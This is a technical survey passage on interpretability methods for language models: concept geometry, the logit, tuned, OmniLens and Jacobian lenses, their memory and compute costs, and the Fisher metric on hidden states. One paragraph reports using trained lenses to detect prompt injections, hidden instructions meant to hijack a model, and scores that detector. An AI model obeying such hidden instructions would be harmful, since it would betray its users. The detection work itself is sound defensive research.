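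The formula also multiplies each concept vector by the inverse square root of the unembedding covariance, which is correct for differences between rows of $W_U$. But the study's main concept vectors are differences between average hidden states, which should be multiplied by the square root itself under the causal inner product. To the extent that the test used hidden-state vectors, it did not test the inner product that Park and colleagues proposed.

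To find where concept directions lie in the spectrum, Acharya and colleagues then computed directions for the same 27 concepts from final-layer hidden states and measured how much of each direction's squared length falls along each eigenvector. They added up these amounts from the top eigenvector down until they reached half of the direction's squared length. The "spectral center of mass" is the share of the total variance covered by that point. A value near 1 means the concept lies in the low-variance tail.

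| Model | Center of mass, concepts | Center of mass, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.783 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.927 | 0.849 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.908 | 0.792 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Mean of 17 models | 0.926 | 0.758 |

By a related measure, the Gini deviation, concepts lean toward the tail of the spectrum in all 17 models. Random directions do too, because a random vector spreads its length evenly over the eigenvectors, while the top tenth of the eigenvectors holds much more than a tenth of the variance. The average deviation for concepts is −0.282, which is 0.082 lower than for matched random directions, so the random directions show roughly 70% of the effect.

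Concepts leaned further toward the tail than that fairer baseline in 13 of 17 models. The exceptions were two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral 7B and OLMoE. If each model's result were an independent fair coin toss, 13 or more would lean this way about 2.5% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that because many of the models belong to the same families.

The basic pattern does not depend much on how the matrix was built. The average deviation stayed between −0.27 and −0.37 when the matrix was centered, built from the full vocabulary, built from input embeddings or weighted by frequency. These figures are not corrected for random directions, so the larger values under frequency weighting may only reflect a steeper spectrum. Adding 15 semantic categories did not change the result. Directions from sparse autoencoders and linear probes also leaned toward the tail, so subtracting averages is unlikely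 to have produced the effect. The lean was almost absent in the input embeddings (−0.009) and reached −0.30 around the middle layers.

Acharya and colleagues found the opposite for differences between rows of $W_U$, which were concentrated in the high-variance directions in the four models they tested. They call this contrast a "dual geometry" and suggest that models rotate meaning into low-variance directions as they process text.

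The relation $v = \Sigma_U^{-1}g$ predicts a contrast of this kind, because the inverse shrinks components along high-variance directions and enlarges the rest. In the four-word example, 72% of the squared length of the gender direction $(2,0)$ lies along the top eigenvector, compared with only 5% for its steering vector $(2,-2)$. The finding therefore fits the causal inner product at least as well as it fits a criticism of it. The match is only qualitative, since the theory concerns contexts where the model predicts "queen", while the study averages hidden states from text that contains the word.

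Acharya and colleagues also found that in four of five models, steering along high-variance directions interfered with the output more than steering along low-variance ones, at strengths where both remained interpretable. Some asymmetry is expected near the output, since $v^{\top}\Sigma_U v$ is by definition the variance of the logit changes. Parts of speech were easier to read from the high-variance directions in six of eight models on English text, but the reverse held for the Qwen 2.5 family and for both models tested on Chinese.

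### Which claims the evidence supports

The evidence that Euclidean angles need some correction is fairly good. Euclidean cosines between concept directions fail in Gemma 2B, and the autoencoder trained on raw Gemma unembeddings also failed. The evidence that the correction must be $\Sigma_U^{-1}$ is much weaker. It comes from 27 concepts in two models, without a comparison to simpler corrections, and the results on hierarchies are hard to distinguish from the effects of high-dimensional whitening alone. The transport experiment does not support the eigenvectors, but it was probably too insensitive to be strong evidence against them.

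A better test would repeat the Gemma comparison with three more inner products: one with random eigenvectors and the true eigenvalues, one that removes only the few directions of largest variance, and one with frequency weights. If related concepts stayed similar and separable ones became orthogonal only under $\Sigma_U^{-1}$, that would suggest its eigenvectors matter. All the matrices are $d \times d$, so the experiment would take minutes.

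The quantity $v^{\top}\Sigma_U v$ measures the variance across tokens of the logit changes caused by adding $v$ to the final hidden state, whether or not any premise about concepts holds. It weights all tokens equally, though, and Xu's experiments show that small logit changes among plausible tokens can matter more than large changes among other tokens. Interpreting a causal cosine of zero as evidence that two concepts are independent is less secure because it requires all the assumptions behind the causal inner product. The derivation also applies only to the final hidden state, and Park and colleagues leave its extension to intermediate layers as an open problem.

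## Decoding hidden states over the whole vocabulary

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ is trained to decode the last layer's hidden states, but analysts often want to know what a model represents in much earlier layers. A lens decodes a hidden state from any layer into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Trained lenses are usually more accurate than untrained ones, but they add a $d \times d$ matrix for each point in the model they decode from. Every lens also produces $V$ scores per token of text, which can fill a GPU's memory unless the program avoids storing them all at once.

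### The logit lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, has no parameters of its own. It applies the model's final normalization and $W_U$ directly to the hidden state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Each later layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final state is $h_\ell$ plus the sum of those outputs. The logit lens sets that sum to zero.

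Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but fails for several other models. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation.

The lens is also biased, because it gives some tokens systematically more probability than the final layer does. The researchers measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree:

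$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

In most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the divergence between the average final-layer distribution and the average lens distribution was 4 to 5 bits. The divergence between the average predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models that differ 75-fold in size, was only 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. The later updates may have a non-zero average, which the model can rely on as a constant. Layers also represent information in different coordinates. In Pythia 12B, for example, the covariance matrices of two layers are less similar the further apart the layers are.

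### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects both problems with a trained map, called a translator, for each layer:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the missing average update, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution, so it requires text but no labels. Belrose and colleagues initialized each translator to the identity and trained it for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or 65.5 million tokens in all. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and had much less bias.

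A translator usually works on neighboring layers with only a modest loss of accuracy. The loss tended to be larger between layers with less similar covariance matrices (rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and loss), so an analyst could compare covariances to decide which layers can share a translator. Translators also transfer to fine-tuned models. One trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna, a chat-tuned version of that model, as one trained on Vicuna itself.

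Reusing $W_U$ keeps the translators small. If the layers of Gemma 2 9B had separate decoders, each layer's decoder would have 917 million parameters, while a translator has 12.8 million. In experiments, separate decoders also took longer to train and often ended up less accurate.

### What a trained lens costs

A translator has $d^2 + d$ parameters. For Llama 3.1 405B, whose width is 16,384, that is 268 million per layer and 33.8 billion for all 126 layers. Training also requires storing a gradient and two running averages for each parameter. With 16-bit parameters and gradients and 32-bit averages, this comes to 12 bytes per parameter, or 406 GB in total.

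The memory needed to store the logits grows in proportion to the number of tokens. For 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 256,000, there are 2.1 billion logits, which take 8.4 GB as 32-bit numbers. The hidden states of the same tokens take 117 MB at Gemma 2 9B's width of 3,584. Training takes more memory because it also requires the final layer's distribution and the gradients.

Lenses applied one at a time can reuse the same memory, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of lenses, but running time does. For Llama 3 8B, multiplying one state by $W_U$ takes 1.05 billion operations, and a forward pass takes about 16 billion per token. Decoding the states at 194 points in the model would therefore take nearly 13 times as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

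### Computing the normalizer one block at a time

Softmax divides each $e^{z_i}$ by the normalizer $Z = \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which depends on every logit. A program can compute it without holding all the logits at once. For each token of text, it keeps the largest logit so far, $m$, and the sum $s$ of $e^{z_j - m}$ over the logits so far. It starts with $m = -\infty$ and $s = 0$, then repeats four steps:

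1. Multiply the 8,192 states by a block of 16,000 rows of $W_U$. The resulting logits take 524 MB.
2. Let $m'$ be the larger of $m$ and the largest logit in the block.
3. Replace $s$ with $s\,e^{m-m'} + \sum_{j \in \text{block}} e^{z_j - m'}$, and $m$ with $m'$.
4. Discard the block's logits and load the next rows.

After sixteen blocks, $\log Z = m + \log s$. Subtracting the maximum $m$ prevents overflow, since $e^{89}$ is already too large for a 32-bit floating-point number.

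Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with logits 1, 3, 2 and 5, and the program takes two at a time. After the first block, the maximum is $m = 3$ and the sum is $s = e^{-2} + 1 = 1.135$. The second block raises the maximum to 5, so the program multiplies the old sum by $e^{-2}$ and adds $e^{-3} + 1$, which gives $s = 1.203$. Then $\log Z = 5 + \log 1.203 = 5.185$, which equals $\log(e^1 + e^3 + e^2 + e^5)$.

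The result is exact apart from rounding, and the amount of arithmetic hardly changes. An analyst who only wants to read a lens can keep the ten highest-scoring tokens in the same pass, without storing the 8.4 GB array.

The same approach works for the full KL divergence. Writing $z^P$ and $z^Q$ for the logits of the final layer and the lens,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i\,(z^P_i - z^Q_i) - \log Z_P + \log Z_Q$$

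The program can accumulate the sum block by block along with the two normalizers. Training also needs the gradient with respect to each lens logit, which is $q_i - p_i$. If the program has discarded the logits, it must recompute them to get this gradient, so saving memory takes extra time.

### OmniLens: translators of low rank

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, address both costs with a system called OmniLens. Its translators have the form

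$$A_\ell = I + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B_\ell C_\ell$$

where $B_\ell$ is $d \times r$, $C_\ell$ is $r \times d$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale, which they set equal to $r$. The matrix $B_\ell$ starts at zero, so each lens begins as a logit lens. With the shift $b_\ell$, a translator has $2dr + d$ parameters.

OmniLens reads six points per layer, in the residual stream, the attention block and the feed-forward block, plus one at each end of the model. The vectors at these points all have width $d$. OmniLens was not tested on single attention heads, which are narrower. The 405B row in the table covers only one point per layer.

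| Model | Lenses | Dense translators | Training memory | Rank-64 translators | Training memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 74 | 43.7 million | 0.5 GB | 7.3 million | 0.09 GB |
| Llama 3 8B | 194 | 3.3 billion | 39 GB | 102 million | 1.2 GB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 482 | 32.4 billion | 388 GB | 509 million | 6.1 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 33.8 billion | 406 GB | 266 million | 3.2 GB |

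To choose the rank, Pettyjohn and colleagues trained lenses of several ranks on the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small for 1,000 steps, using the full KL divergence:

| Rank | Parameters relative to dense | Divergence, last layer | Divergence, mean of 12 layers | Same top token as dense lens, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.1% | 0.055 | 0.799 | 57% |
| 64 | 16.7% | 0.043 | 0.600 | 70% |
| 128 | 33.3% | 0.040 | 0.574 | 75% |
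| 384 | 100% | 0.036 | 0.539 | 79% |
| Dense | 100% | 0.041 | 0.543 | n/a |

They settled on rank 64, beyond which the divergence improves slowly. The small differences in the last layer mean little, because the divergence of dense lenses trained with three random seeds ranged from 0.039 to 0.049.

The last column matters more to someone who reads the decoded tokens. At rank 64, the top token differs from the dense lens's in 30% of cases on average and in 43% at the earliest layer. Even at rank 384, where the divergences are almost equal, it differs in 21%. Two lenses can therefore approximate the final distribution equally well and still lead a reader to interpret the same hidden state differently. The study doesn't report how often two dense lenses with different seeds disagree, so some of the difference may not be due to rank.

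### Training at rank 64 and cutting down to rank 64

Dense translators are not close to low-rank, despite the success of rank 64. Pettyjohn and colleagues took the trained dense translators for GPT-2 Small, subtracted the identity and computed the best rank-64 approximation of the remainder. This approximation retained only 59% of the sum of squared entries, and using it in the lens raised the last layer's divergence by 54%. Projecting onto 64 random directions raised the divergence more than tenfold. A translator trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the dense one.

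A translator only has to be accurate on activations that the model produces, and only errors that change the output distribution matter. The usual low-rank approximation ignores both facts. Suppose that activations have variance 100 along one coordinate and 0.01 along another, and that the dense translator adds 0.1 times the first coordinate and 1 times the second. The usual rank-one approximation keeps the larger entry, 1, and drops the 0.1, which causes a mean squared error of $0.1^2 \times 100 = 1$. Keeping the 0.1 instead would cause an error of 0.01. Training finds the better choice because errors are measured on real activations.

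The experiment therefore shows that plain truncation is a poor way to compress a lens. Compressing a trained lens in a way that accounts for the activation covariance might still work, but the researchers did not try this.

### Scoring only some of the vocabulary

Low-rank translators don't reduce the number of logits. For that, OmniLens offers two training objectives that compare the distributions on selected tokens.

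The top-$k$ objective keeps the $k$ tokens that the final layer considers most likely, rescales both distributions to sum to 1 over those tokens, and computes the divergence between them. The lens never has to score the rest of the vocabulary, but the objective is biased. Suppose the probabilities after "She poured the milk into the" are as follows:

| Token | Final layer | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.5 | 0.25 |
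| glass | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| bowl | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| jug | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With $k = 2$, both distributions become 0.625 for "cup" and 0.375 for "glass", so the objective is zero and training does not correct the lens. The lens still assigns its highest probability to "jug", and the full divergence is 0.347 nats.

The other objective computes the terms for the top tokens exactly and estimates the rest from a sample. Let $H$ be the set of top tokens, and draw $n$ other tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ with probabilities $r_t$:

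$$\hat{D} = \sum_{i \in H} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{p_{t_j}}{r_{t_j}} \log\frac{p_{t_j}}{q_{t_j}}$$

This estimate is correct on average, because a token's chance of being drawn cancels the division by $r_t$:

$$\sum_{t \notin H} r_t \cdot \frac{p_t}{r_t} \log\frac{p_t}{q_t} = \sum_{t \notin H} p_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

By default, OmniLens draws tokens in proportion to their final-layer probabilities. In the example, "cup" and "glass" contribute 0.555, and the program draws "bowl" or "jug" with equal chance. Drawing "bowl" gives an estimate of 0.416 and drawing "jug" gives 0.277, which average to the true value of 0.347.

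The sampled gradient is also correct on average, because neither the draws nor their weights depend on the lens. This requires each $q_i$ to be the lens's true probability, normalized over the whole vocabulary. In a synthetic test with 200 tokens, Pettyjohn and colleagues averaged the sampled gradient over 4,000 draws and came within 0.2% of the exact gradient, while the top-$k$ gradient was off by 63%. After later steps such as clipping, the gradient may no longer be correct on average.

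The released program computes the normalizer in vocabulary blocks. (An appendix still describes holding each complete row of logits, as the version that trained the 70B lenses did.) Computing the normalizer already requires every lens logit, so a program could add up the remaining terms exactly instead of sampling them. It would have to store or recompute the final layer's logits for each block. The paper compares its objectives only with a full-divergence program whose memory use grows by an estimated seven bytes for every pair of text token and vocabulary entry, so it doesn't show that sampling saves memory compared with a fully blockwise program.

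### Savings and accuracy on GPT-2 Small

The next comparison uses one rank-64 lens for each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, after 1,000 training steps. The memory figures are peak usage on each 40 GB A100 GPU.

| Objective | Tokens scored | Memory | Text tokens per second | Divergence, last layer | Mean | First four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full divergence | 50,257 | 16.3 GB | 60,800 | 0.043 | 0.600 | 1.019 |
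| Top-$k$ | 256 | 4.7 GB | 96,500 | 0.054 | 1.053 | 1.893 |
| Top-$k$ | 1,024 | 5.0 GB | 28,900 | 0.046 | 0.780 | 1.413 |
| Exact top, sampled rest | 256 + 256 | 8.2 GB | 50,900 | 0.067 | 0.637 | 1.062 |
| Sampling only | 512 | 8.2 GB | 50,000 | 0.194 | 0.879 | 1.334 |

Top-$k$ with 256 tokens saves 71% of the memory and remains accurate in the last layer, but it nearly doubles the divergence in the first four layers. Early lenses probably put much of their probability on tokens outside the final layer's top 256, where this objective cannot correct them. Adding the sample removes almost all of that increase and still halves the memory. The last-layer result with the sample is less certain, since it ranged from 0.045 to 0.067 across three seeds with 512 + 512 tokens.

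Sampling alone got worse as the sample grew, reaching a last-layer divergence of 1.073 with 1,536 tokens. This is surprising because a larger sample should make the estimate less noisy. Pettyjohn and colleagues attribute the result to unstable optimization under their fixed training settings, but they have not identified the cause.

Scoring fewer tokens doesn't always save time. With 1,024 tokens, top-$k$ runs at less than half the speed of the full divergence. The full divergence uses a dense product, which can reuse each row of $W_U$ for many text tokens, whereas top-$k$ selects a different list of rows for each text token, scattered across the matrix.

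Those separate lists can also use more memory than they save. The simplest program copies the selected rows for every text token into one array. For 8,192 text tokens, 512 selected tokens each and a width of 4,096, that array takes 68.7 GB in 32-bit numbers. The full set of logits for Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 would take 4.2 GB. OmniLens avoids the copy with a fused kernel, a GPU program that performs several steps without writing intermediate results to memory. Each thread reads one hidden state and one row of $W_U$, computes their dot product in a register and writes one logit. This reduces peak memory for the step to 0.15 GB. A simpler program could also avoid the 68.7 GB array by copying rows for 128 text tokens at a time, which takes 1.1 GB.

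### From 8 billion to 405 billion parameters

The relative savings are much smaller on larger models, where the model takes up more of the memory. With 194 lenses on Llama 3 8B and two passages of 1,024 tokens, the full divergence needs 24.4 GB, top-$k$ 22.3 GB and the sampled version 21.1 GB. With longer passages of 4,096 tokens, the full divergence runs out of memory on a 40 GB GPU, while the other two need about 32 GB. At 8,192 tokens, all three fail.

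Pettyjohn and colleagues trained all 482 lenses for Llama 3.3 70B on 96 GPUs, four per node, in about 360 node-hours. The sampled objective used 34.7 GB per GPU, and the full divergence would also have fitted, at 35.5 GB. Low-rank translators made this run possible, because OmniLens keeps a complete copy of the lenses on every GPU and dense translators would have needed 388 GB on each. Dividing the dense translators among the 96 GPUs would reduce this to about 4 GB each but require more communication. The lenses are independent, so an analyst could also train a few at a time, running the model again for each group.

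The run on Llama 3.1 405B was a much smaller test. It trained 126 rank-64 lenses on passages of 256 tokens, using the top-$k$ objective with $k = 256$, and stopped after eight optimizer steps. The lenses saw fewer than 200,000 tokens, compared with about 98 million for the 70B model. The training loss fell from 57.6 to 40.2, and memory peaked at 37.1 GB per GPU. The researchers say the run shows that the program can load the model and train lenses at this scale, but does not show that the lenses are useful.

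### Do the trained lenses help?

Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated three earlier applications of lenses. The first detects prompt injections (instructions hidden in a text to hijack the model) by checking whether the layer-by-layer predictions look unusual. They scored the detector by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. On five classification tasks, the OmniLens detector scored 0.997 on average for all three models. The untrained logit lens did about as well, scoring between 0.995 and 0.999, and over all ten tasks it did better on Llama 3 8B (0.920 against 0.893). The trained lenses were ahead only on the 70B model (0.889 against 0.862).

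Training was more useful for choosing a layer at which to insert a missing fact. At a deliberately strong setting, the layer chosen with OmniLens achieved 61% of the best possible gain on the 8B model and 82% on the 70B model. The layer chosen with the logit lens was the last one for both models, and it achieved 34% and 66%.

The third application looks for the parts of a model that produce toxic text. On Llama 3 8B, intervening on feed-forward outputs reduced toxicity most, even though the lenses' signal for toxic tokens was weakest there. The rank correlation between signal and reduction was −0.43, but with only six kinds of reading point, this could easily be chance. On the 70B model, disabling the attention heads that the lenses flagged worked no better than disabling random ones.

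### The Jacobian lens

Training a lens to match the final distribution can reward it for guessing the answer from clues in a middle-layer state, even when the model has so far computed only an intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues, who introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, observed that tuned lenses tend to "skip ahead" in this way.

Their lens asks how a small change to a hidden state would affect the final one. The Jacobian $\partial h_{L,t'}/\partial h_{\ell,t}$ is the $d \times d$ matrix that gives this effect, to first order, for a change at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ and a result at the last layer $L$ and position $t'$. It differs from context to context, so the lens averages it over passages $x$ and positions $t$, after adding up the effects on the current and all later positions:

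$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\Big], \qquad q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Setting $J_\ell = I$ gives the logit lens. This version of the average comes from *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), which follows the original code. The paper also skips the first 16 positions of each passage, where activations have unusual statistics.

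*Silent Alarm* (2026) describes the decoded distribution as the content that the model could put into words later. The distribution is not a forecast of the next token. The lens provides a direction for each token $i$, $J_\ell^{\top}w_i$, where $w_i$ is the token's row of $W_U$. Researchers can add or remove this direction to test its effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts this as an advantage over the logit and tuned lenses, which are mainly tools for reading.

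Fitting the lens requires many backward passes, but no training, labels or logits. One backward pass starts from a single coordinate of the final state, summed over positions, and yields the matching row of the Jacobian for every layer and source position. Each passage therefore needs one forward pass and $d$ backward passes. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300 passages of 128 tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters and width $d = 4{,}096$, that takes about $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or seven hours on a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. Llama 3.1 405B would take 59 days on the same GPU, because the model is wider and each pass takes more computation.

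The result is one $d \times d$ matrix per layer, the same size as a dense translator or an activation covariance, with no gradient or optimizer state to store. Decoding a hidden state with the lens still produces $V$ logits, which a program can process in blocks.

Researchers disagree on how much text the average needs. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand passages. *Silent Alarm* uses 100 and says that this is the number Gurnee and colleagues recommend. The amount needed may depend on which positions matter. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the large Jacobians occur mainly at nearby pairs of positions and a few special ones, and proposes discarding the rest as noise.

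Because the lens averages over contexts, it misses a direction that promotes a token in half of them and suppresses it equally in the other half. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) relates a direction's prominence in the lens to how strongly later layers amplify it and how consistent its effect is across positions and contexts. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe a refinement, the J++-lens, that averages separately over eight clusters of similar activations and then combines the averages with fitted weights. It takes no more storage than the original lens, but fitting the weights requires labeled tasks.

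The Jacobian lens works best in a band of middle layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that the lens's matrix comes from the model's own computation and not from a decoding objective, so a failure to decode can be evidence about the architecture. A tuned lens is better for tracking how close each layer is to the final prediction, while the Jacobian lens is better for studying what a state would contribute to the output.

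An analyst who wants to decode only a few vectors can avoid building $J_\ell$. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) computes the product of a Jacobian and a vector directly, which takes a small, fixed number of passes per context instead of $d$. The method needs second derivatives, which fast attention routines don't support, so the model runs more slowly. It also repeats the work for every vector, so building the full matrix takes less computation once the number of vectors approaches the model's width.

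## The Fisher metric that the output distribution places on hidden states

The Jacobian lens estimates how a change in a middle layer affects the final hidden state. The Fisher metric measures how much a change in a hidden state alters the model's prediction. Two hidden states are close under this metric if they lead to nearly the same output probabilities, however far apart they are in Euclidean distance.

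### From KL divergence to a covariance of token rows

Let $h$ be the final hidden state after normalization, and let $A(h) = \log \sum_i e^{w_i \cdot h}$ be the logarithm of the softmax normalizer, where $w_i$ is token $i$'s row of $W_U$. The gradient of $A$ is the average row under the model's prediction, $\bar{w}_p = \sum_i p_i w_i$. Adding a vector $\delta$ to $h$ changes $\log p_i$ by $w_i \cdot \delta - A(h+\delta) + A(h)$. Averaging this over the original probabilities and reversing the sign gives the KL divergence between the two predictions:

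$$D(p_h\,\|\,p_{h+\delta}) = A(h+\delta) - A(h) - \bar{w}_p \cdot \delta$$

The right-hand side is the gap between $A$ and its tangent at $h$, so for small $\delta$ it depends on the second derivatives of $A$:

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}G\,\delta, \qquad G = \sum_i p_i (w_i - \bar{w}_p)(w_i - \bar{w}_p)^{\top} = W_U^{\top}\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\right)W_U$$

This $d \times d$ matrix is the Fisher metric, the covariance of the rows of $W_U$ when tokens are drawn from the model's predicted distribution. ($G$ stood for the Gram matrix in earlier sections.) *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) derives the same matrix as the average outer product of score vectors. The score of token $i$ is the gradient of $\log p_i$, which equals $w_i - \bar{w}_p$.

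The quantity $\delta^{\top}G\delta$ is the variance of the logit changes that $\delta$ causes, with each token weighted by its probability, so shifts between plausible tokens count most, as in Xu's experiments. If every token has probability $1/V$, $G$ equals $\Sigma_U$, the covariance behind the causal inner product, so that inner product weights all tokens equally, whatever the model predicts.

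The four-word vocabulary from the section on the causal inner product shows how much the context matters. Its rows are $(0,0)$ for "king", $(2,0)$ for "queen", $(2,2)$ for "roi" and $(4,2)$ for "reine". Suppose the model considers male and female words equally likely and gives French words a total probability of $q$. Then

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1+a & a \\ a & a \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = 4q(1-q)$$

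With $q = 0.5$, this is $\Sigma_U$. With $q = 0.12$, $a$ falls to 0.42, and with $q = 0.00005$ it is only 0.0002. A step along $(0,1)$, which promotes only the French words, then has a squared length 5,000 times smaller than under $\Sigma_U$, because the model gives those words almost no probability.

### A different matrix for every context

An analyst computes $\Sigma_U$ once per model, but $G$ changes with every token of text. For Gemma 2 9B, forming $G$ for one context takes the same $6.6 \times 10^{12}$ operations as forming $W_U^{\top}W_U$, or a third of a second at 20 trillion operations per second. A million contexts would take almost four days, and storing their matrices in 32-bit numbers would take 51 TB.

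An average over $N$ contexts is much cheaper. If $\bar{p}$ is the average prediction and $\bar{w}_x$ is the average row under the prediction in context $x$,

$$\bar{G} = W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(\bar{p})\,W_U - \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \bar{w}_x\bar{w}_x^{\top}$$

The first term takes a lot of computation, but the program computes it only once. For each context, the program computes the probabilities, the vector $\bar{w}_x$ and one outer product.

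The formula also shows that, if the average prediction matches the token frequencies, the frequency-weighted covariance used in Zipfian whitening equals $\bar{G}$ plus the covariance of $\bar{w}_x$ across contexts. The frequency-weighted covariance therefore mixes the model's uncertainty within each context with the differences between contexts.

### Products and iterative solvers

Steering and attribution usually need $G$ in one particular context, but they rarely need its entries. To multiply $G$ by a vector $v$, a program takes three steps:

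1. Compute the logit changes $a = W_U v$.
2. Subtract their average under $p$ and multiply each by its probability, which gives $b_i = p_i(a_i - \sum_j p_j a_j)$.
3. Return $W_U^{\top}b$.

This takes $4Vd$, or about $3.7 \times 10^9$, operations and stores vectors of 256,000 numbers at 1 MB each. As with $\Sigma_U$, forming the matrix takes as many operations as $d/2$ such products, which is 1,792 here.

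Finding the hidden-state change that has a desired effect means solving $(G + \tau I)x = b$. The ridge term $\tau$ matters because a confident prediction concentrates on few tokens, which leaves $G$ nearly singular. Conjugate gradients solves the system with one product per step. If $\kappa$ is the condition number of $G + \tau I$, the residual after $k$ steps, relative to the length of $b$, is at most

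$$2\sqrt{\kappa}\left(\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}-1}{\sqrt{\kappa}+1}\right)^{k}$$

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) typically sets $\tau$ to 1% of the largest eigenvalue of $G$. Then $\kappa$ is at most 101, so 85 steps guarantee a relative residual of $10^{-6}$, whatever the model's width or vocabulary size. With a ridge term 100 times smaller, the same guarantee takes about 960 steps. Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by $G$. The Lanczos method finds the leading eigenvalues and directions, and it also needs only products of $G$ with vectors.

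For a single context, the iterative route is slower than its operation count suggests, because reading $W_U$ takes far longer than the arithmetic. A plain program reads $W_U$ twice for each product, which takes 3.7 milliseconds at 2 terabytes per second. Eighty-five products take 0.31 seconds, about as long as building $G$. The iterative route is faster when the program handles many contexts together, because it can use each reading of $W_U$ for all of them, and the arithmetic for 85 steps would take only 16 milliseconds per context.

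### Keeping only the most probable tokens

A program can also keep the $K$ most probable tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. The resulting metric is $G_S = BB^{\top}$, where each column of $B$ is a kept token's centered row multiplied by the square root of its rescaled probability. Its rank is at most $K-1$, and the Woodbury identity replaces the $d \times d$ system with a $K \times K$ one:

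$$(BB^{\top} + \tau I)^{-1}b = \frac{1}{\tau}\left[b - B(\tau I + B^{\top}B)^{-1}B^{\top}b\right]$$

With $K = 512$ and Gemma's width, building $B^{\top}B$ takes 1.9 billion operations, about half of one exact product.

Splitting the variance into parts shows what truncation loses. If the kept tokens hold a share $s$ of the probability, and $T$ denotes the discarded tokens,

$$G = s\,G_S + (1-s)\,G_T + s(1-s)(\bar{w}_S - \bar{w}_T)(\bar{w}_S - \bar{w}_T)^{\top}$$

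The last term measures movement of probability between the kept and discarded groups, and $G_S$ omits it. In the four-word example with $q = 0.12$, keeping only "king" and "queen" retains 88% of the probability, but the truncated metric gives the direction $(0,1)$ a squared length of zero, when the true value is 0.42. *Fisher-IRG* (2026) instead computes the scores from the full distribution and drops tokens only when summing the outer products. This truncation recovers 0.06 of the 0.42.

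The discarded probability matters most when the analysis concerns tokens to which the model assigns low probability, or when the ridge term $\tau$ is small. An inverse amplifies low-variance directions, which truncation is most likely to set to zero. If $\eta$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the truncation error, the solution of the regularized system changes by at most a fraction $\eta/\tau$.

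*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) reports the values needed to apply this bound. At the start of one steering path, the Frobenius norm of $G$ was 0.203, and keeping 2,000 tokens produced an error of about 0.0001. The ridge term was 0.005, so truncation changed the solution by at most about 2%.

Their contexts are unusually favorable, however, because they selected positions where the three most likely tokens were all relevant to the concept and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. In the contexts that Picozzi used to study the spectrum of $G$, the top 512 tokens held only 90% of the probability on average. They did not reach 99% in any context, and the top 1,024 tokens reached it in only 6% of contexts. A calculation with the full vocabulary reproduced the fitted decay between the 2nd and 80th eigenvalues, so the leading eigenvalues were less sensitive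 to leaving out the other tokens.

### Pulling the metric back to earlier layers

For a hidden state at layer $\ell$, let $J$ be the Jacobian of the remaining layers in that context. A small change $\delta$ at layer $\ell$ changes the final state by about $J\delta$, so its effect on the prediction is

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}G_\ell\,\delta, \qquad G_\ell = J^{\top}GJ$$

This metric is called the pullback Fisher metric. It uses the Jacobian of a single context, whereas the Jacobian lens uses an average over many. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) uses each input token's contribution to the metric's trace to decide which tokens a model can drop.

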